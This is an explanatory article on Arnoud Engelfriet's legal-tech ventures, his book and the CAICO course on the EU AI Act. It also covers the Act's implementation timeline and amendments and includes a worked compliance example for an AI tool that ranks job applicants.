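DAS and JuriBlox signed their partnership on 24 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT six days later. The timing was unfortunate for JuriBlox because much of the work on Lynn had gone into labelling sentences so that a model could recognise a security clause. A large language model can recognise such a clause from a plain instruction, and can also explain its answer and propose new wording.

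Engelfriet was cautious when Advocatie asked him about generative AI. He said there was a lot of hype and that the challenge was to offer customers something of real value. He objected that systems like ChatGPT give different answers to the same question, each presented as the definitive truth, whereas lawyers know that interpretation and context matter. He proposed that a specialised provider restrict the AI to one possible answer and use the customer's own data, models and texts. JuriBlox planned to build more AI into document generation, workflow and review.

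A system like Lynn has the consistency he wanted, since a fixed model and a fixed table always return the same advice for the same text, but it was just as consistent about California.

A test by his own firm also somewhat weakened his complaint about varying answers. In *Kun je AI vertrouwen voor juridisch werk?* ("Can you trust AI for legal work?"), Caspers, Engelfriet and colleagues (2025) put 75 legal questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. They asked the free versions each question twice to see whether the answers changed. They soon stopped repeating questions to the paid versions, because the answers were so consistent that a second round would have added nothing.

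Experienced lawyers graded the answers. The paid versions of Claude and ChatGPT did best, but every system sometimes cited court decisions or articles of law that don't exist, so the paper advises readers to verify every reference. It also says the paid systems were very good at sorting contract clauses, which is what Lynn's topic model does, although the test consisted of questions about law and included no contracts to sort. The tested systems are now almost two years old, and current ones are considerably stronger.

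Retraining a language model for legal work would have been a poor option for a company the size of JuriBlox. In a comparison of legal AI tools, ICTRecht described such retraining as very time-consuming and costly.

Neither Engelfriet nor JuriBlox appears to have announced that Lynn has closed or that it now runs on a language model. Legaltech Hub's directory entry, *Lynn Legal by JuriBlox*, still describes a free basic review and decision trees trained on old NDAs, but such entries can easily stay online after a service ends. Stanford CodeX's *JuriBlox*, reviewed in June 2026, lists the company as active and its products as document generation, contract workflow and privacy administration, but doesn't mention Lynn.

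The accounts suggest that the business has struggled. According to Liza's *Information about JuriBlox*, from a company data site, the company's debts exceeded its assets by about €386,000 in 2021 and €831,000 in 2024. Liza's *Information about JuriBlox Software* shows that a sister company's assets exceeded its debts by €541,000 in 2021, but by 2024 its debts exceeded its assets by about €65,000. Language models may have contributed, but the sister company was already declining steeply in 2022, before they could have had much effect.

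## Books, courses and views on the EU AI Act

Engelfriet wrote practical guides to technology law for years before turning to the AI Act. The Dutch bookseller Wristers lists his *ICT en recht* ("ICT and law") and his handbooks on ICT contracts and on compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to the author note in the American edition of his *AI and Algorithms*, he has written over a dozen books.

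The GDPR handbooks look like the nearest model for his work on AI. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. These officers needed books and training, which a firm like ICTRecht could sell. The AI Act created a similar demand, although it doesn't require anyone to appoint an AI compliance officer.

By then he had started the ICTRecht Academy, the firm's training arm, and he oversees the quality of its courses. He is also a part-time lecturer at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, though his author notes don't include the subject he teaches there.

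The AI Act is one of many recent EU laws on technology. In *Wetwijs in het Digitale Decennium* (2024) ("Law-wise in the Digital Decade"), his slides for a June talk, Engelfriet sorted the EU's digital plans into eight areas, including digital identity, data and privacy, and cyber resilience. That year he and D.J.G. Visser also wrote an article on AI and copyright, which *AI (Act) en auteursrecht* (2024) cites. EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the rights holder objects. Engelfriet and Visser discuss whether objecting works.

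### *AI and Algorithms*

Engelfriet's *AI and algorithms* came out on 2 January 2024, seven months before the AI Act entered into force. He wrote it for lawyers, compliance officers and AI product managers, and built it around two European texts.

The AI Act is a binding law that bans a few uses of AI, sets strict duties for high-risk systems, requires openness about systems like chatbots, and leaves most others alone. The voluntary Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in 2019 by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, propose that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust.

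The guidelines contain seven requirements, which chapters 3 to 9 of the book cover in order: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and diversity, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The first two chapters introduce AI and the Act, and the last sums up the material using a checklist that the same expert group made for the guidelines.

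TechTarget's interview with Engelfriet, *What business leaders should know about EU AI Act compliance*, confuses the guidelines with the Act. It traces the term "trustworthy AI" to a first draft of the Act in 2019, but the Commission didn't publish that draft until 2021. The difference matters to companies because ignoring the guidelines is illegal only where the Act or another law has the same requirement.

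The EU formally adopted the Act in spring 2024, so Engelfriet must have written the first edition largely from drafts. Dutch law professors Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2024) had predicted in a discussion of the 2021 draft that its "pyramid" of risk classes would survive. The pyramid survived, but the text became more complex, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Engelfriet later told TechTarget that many people were struggling because they worked with earlier drafts. Readers who relied only on his first edition may have had the same trouble.

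He wrote the revised edition with Machiel Takens, and it appeared on 21 October 2025 with 301 pages. The first edition promised to help readers take the Act and the guidelines apart and understand them. The second adds tools for doing the work:

- flowcharts for finding a system's risk class
- "use case cards", short descriptions of what a system is for and who uses it
- checklists for quality management
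- plans for monitoring a system after its release

It also connects the Act to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and to a voluntary American framework for AI risks. The intended readers now include machine learning engineers and policy makers.

Wristers describes this edition as a guide to Europe's "final AI Act", but the EU amended the Act nine months later. The amendment changed several deadlines, the duty to train staff and the list of banned uses. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it also revised the rules on monitoring AI systems after release, so the book's monitoring plans are worth checking against the new text.

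### The CAICO course

The book is also the textbook for CAICO, ICTRecht's certified course for AI compliance officers. The firm developed the course from an earlier one on AI compliance and governance, and advertised it in *Opleiding tot AI Compliance Officer* (2023) ("Training to become an AI Compliance Officer") before the EU adopted the Act.

CAICO is for professionals who regularly deal with AI, including lawyers, privacy officers, auditors, developers and project managers. It requires no prior knowledge, whereas knowledge of data protection is essential for a competing course, Maastricht University's *AI Trust and Privacy Compliance Officer*.

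According to ICTRecht's *Certified AI Compliance Officer (CAICO®) Course*, students spend about 8 hours on online lessons and 18 hours in class, breaks included, and need more time to read the book and the Act. They work on a realistic case on each of the three training days:

1. On the first day they decide whether a system legally counts as AI, find its risk class, and work out what to explain to users and how people should supervise it.
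2. The second day covers accuracy, safety and risk management. Students fill in a use case card and draft parts of an AI policy.
3. The third day covers personal data, intellectual property and the effects of AI on fundamental rights.

The exam, a few weeks later, is an online multiple-choice test of about three hours on the whole textbook and the online lessons. Candidates may consult any material, but they may not use AI tools or ask other people. Such a test can show whether someone can find and apply a rule, but not whether they could persuade a product manager to postpone a launch, which may be the harder part of the job.

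People who pass may use the title CAICO. Since 1 May 2026 they have needed an active registration to keep using it, and they must earn credits for further training every year. The CCLTE foundation, which ICTRecht describes as independent, runs the certification. Anyone can work as an AI compliance officer without the certificate.

ICTRecht's *About the course* reports over 1,400 graduates and an average rating of 8 out of 10 in 2025. The rating shows that students liked the course but doesn't measure whether they became good at the work. The Belgian AI company ML6 has also offered the course in Ghent, according to its *CAICO® certification*.

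ICTRecht has a large financial interest in the subject. The course costs €3,700 before VAT, up from €3,075 in an earlier brochure. If 1,400 students had paid €3,000 each, the total would be €4.2 million. ICTRecht also sells a one-day training on the AI Act for €975, which counts towards the yearly credits. Engelfriet is a partner in the firm and the course's main lecturer, so he benefits when organisations follow his advice to train AI compliance officers.

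### When the AI Act applies

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. These are the main ones as of December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, and the duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
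| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; enforcement of the rules already in effect |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; labelling of AI-generated content by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as employment and education |
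| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

Houthoff's *AI Act* (2026), an update from a Dutch law firm, also lists 2 August 2030 as the last date for high-risk systems in the public sector.

The high-risk duties for areas such as employment were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. The main problem was that the official technical standards weren't ready. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the matching duties.

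The amendment also softened the literacy duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to support this. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the burden on smaller companies as one reason. A company can probably meet the new duty with less training than before, so course providers may sell less.

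### A worked example: a tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a Dutch retailer gets 500 applications for store manager jobs. It buys a tool that reads the CVs and ranks the applicants, and recruiters invite those near the top to interview. The book's approach is to classify the system first and then go through the seven requirements.

The Act covers AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce a result. A program that only removes applicants without a driving licence follows a fixed rule, so it probably falls outside the Act. The Act does cover a tool that learned to rank people from earlier hiring decisions.

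**What is the risk class?** The tool is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk areas. The exception for minor tasks, such as converting all CVs to one format, never covers systems that profile people, as this tool does. The retailer can still use it under strict conditions. If the tool also judged applicants' emotions from video interviews, the Act would normally forbid that feature.

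The company that developed the tool is the "provider". It must manage the risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, make human supervision possible and ensure that the tool is accurate and secure. The retailer is the "deployer". It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of supervision, keep the tool's logs for at least six months and inform the applicants. Jovović, Gelmers and Hofman (2025) warn employers in *Ook in het arbeidsrecht krijgen we met de AI-verordening te maken* ("Employment law also has to deal with the AI Act") that fines can reach 3% of turnover.

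The retailer's compliance officer could then turn the seven requirements into questions like these:

| Requirement | What to check |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Can recruiters overrule the ranking, and do they ever do so? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Does the same CV get the same rank in a different file format? |
| Privacy and data governance | Which personal data does the tool use, and on what legal basis? |
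| Transparency | Can a recruiter explain a low rank to the applicant? |
| Fairness and diversity | Do equally qualified men and women get similar ranks? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Does the tool shut out people with unusual careers? |
| Accountability | Who handles complaints, and who can switch the tool off? |

Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply, and the recruiters invite 60 of the men and 24 of the women. That is 20% of the men and 12% of the women, so the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of unfairness, but the AI Act sets no threshold.

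The gap doesn't prove discrimination, since the men may have had more management experience. The officer should therefore compare applicants with similar experience. If the gap remains, the tool may have learned from the retailer's past decisions to mark people down for career breaks or part-time work. Deleting the applicants' sex from the CVs wouldn't solve this, because the CVs would still contain the other clues.

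Testing for ethnic bias is harder, because the GDPR normally forbids using data on ethnic origin. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment extended it to deployers, so the retailer may now use such data to look for bias if this is strictly necessary and strict safeguards are in place.

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to the retailer until December 2027, but the GDPR already does. PONT Data&Privacy's *Mogen wij AI gebruiken voor cv-screening of ranking van sollicitanten?* (2026) ("May we use AI for CV screening or ranking applicants?") also recommends checking supplier contracts, test results, bias monitoring and the procedure for objections.

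Older tools may be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. While the amendment was still a draft, Dutch MPs asked why systems sold before the new deadline would never have to comply unless they changed significantly, according to the political information site 1848. A retailer buying a tool now could write the requirements into the contract instead of relying on the Act.

### Trusting people instead of machines

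Engelfriet told TechTarget that "You cannot really trust a machine", only its designers and operators. He had described his experience auditing predictive hiring tools in a Rocket-Hire podcast on hiring, *The Future Awaits! Navigating Global AI Ethics and Governance with Arnoud Engelfriet*, and had given a reason for this view there. He said an AI system's decisions are difficult to understand completely, so at some point one has "to trust the people that made the AI system". This puts the responsibility on people, who can answer questions and repair the system.

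The podcast's host, Charles Handler, said organisations should study locally how their tools behave. This is a serious problem for Engelfriet's view, because an honest and competent developer may not know how a tool treats a particular employer's applicants. Engelfriet didn't intend Lynn's California error, and found it by looking at the results. His view allows for such studies, since he includes the operators among the people to trust and audits tools himself. But the retailer in the example would learn more from its own invitation rates than from the developer's reputation.

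### Slower innovation, but not the end of it

Engelfriet expects innovation under the Act to be "slower than before", but a little safer for customers. He doesn't think the Act will stop innovation, because its duties depend on the risk and companies can try out new systems in "regulatory sandboxes", which are test environments away from the market.

Many companies were less relaxed. In September 2025 the Dutch member of parliament Valize cited a call for a two-year pause from dozens of European technology companies and other parties in *Motie van het lid Valize* (2025) ("Motion by member Valize"). He argued that unclear rules created financial and legal risks, including for small businesses. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *Cabinet supports Digital Omnibus, but puts the brakes on postponing AI Act* (2025), the Dutch cabinet, responding to a different motion, rejected any further delay because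 it would create more uncertainty for businesses.

Events have partly supported the critics. In the Omnibus, EU lawmakers acknowledged that the burden was heavier than expected, and blamed late standards and slow preparation by member states. Countries also have until August 2027 to open a sandbox, so the test environments Engelfriet mentioned may not be available everywhere yet.

Delays like these can be fixed without changing the Act's basic design, but some critics also object to the design. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly postponed the problem. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees with Engelfriet that duties should depend on risk, but finds that important parts of the Act don't follow this principle. He thinks careful implementation can correct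 those parts.

Engelfriet's claim about safety is also open to dispute. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha (2025) questions whether the Act will deliver the protection it promises. It is too early to settle either point for high-risk systems, because the Act's main rules for them don't apply yet.

ICTRecht's unsigned blog post *Recap* advised organisations to keep preparing while the delay was still uncertain. The advice was prudent, and it also suited a firm that sells preparation services. The delay later gave companies that had ignored the advice another 16 months for systems such as hiring tools.

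### More than data protection

Many CAICO students come from data, privacy and risk departments. Engelfriet told TechTarget that he welcomed this because "AI compliance is more than data protection". The legal argument for his claim is strong. The GDPR covers the use of personal data, whereas the AI Act is mainly about whether a system is safe and reliable, according to ICTRecht's *Discover everything about the AI Act. Download our Cheat Sheet*. An AI system that controls a factory machine may use no personal data and still injure someone.

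It is less clear that organisations need a separate officer for this. AI systems that make decisions about people almost always use personal data, and ICTRecht's own factsheet, *De AI Act* ("The AI Act"), calls AI and data protection inseparable. In the hiring example, a data protection officer would already ask about the legal basis, automated decisions and information for applicants. A small retailer could reasonably have that officer learn about accuracy tests and technical documentation too. A company that develops hiring tools has far more duties under the Act, and so a better reason to employ a specialist.
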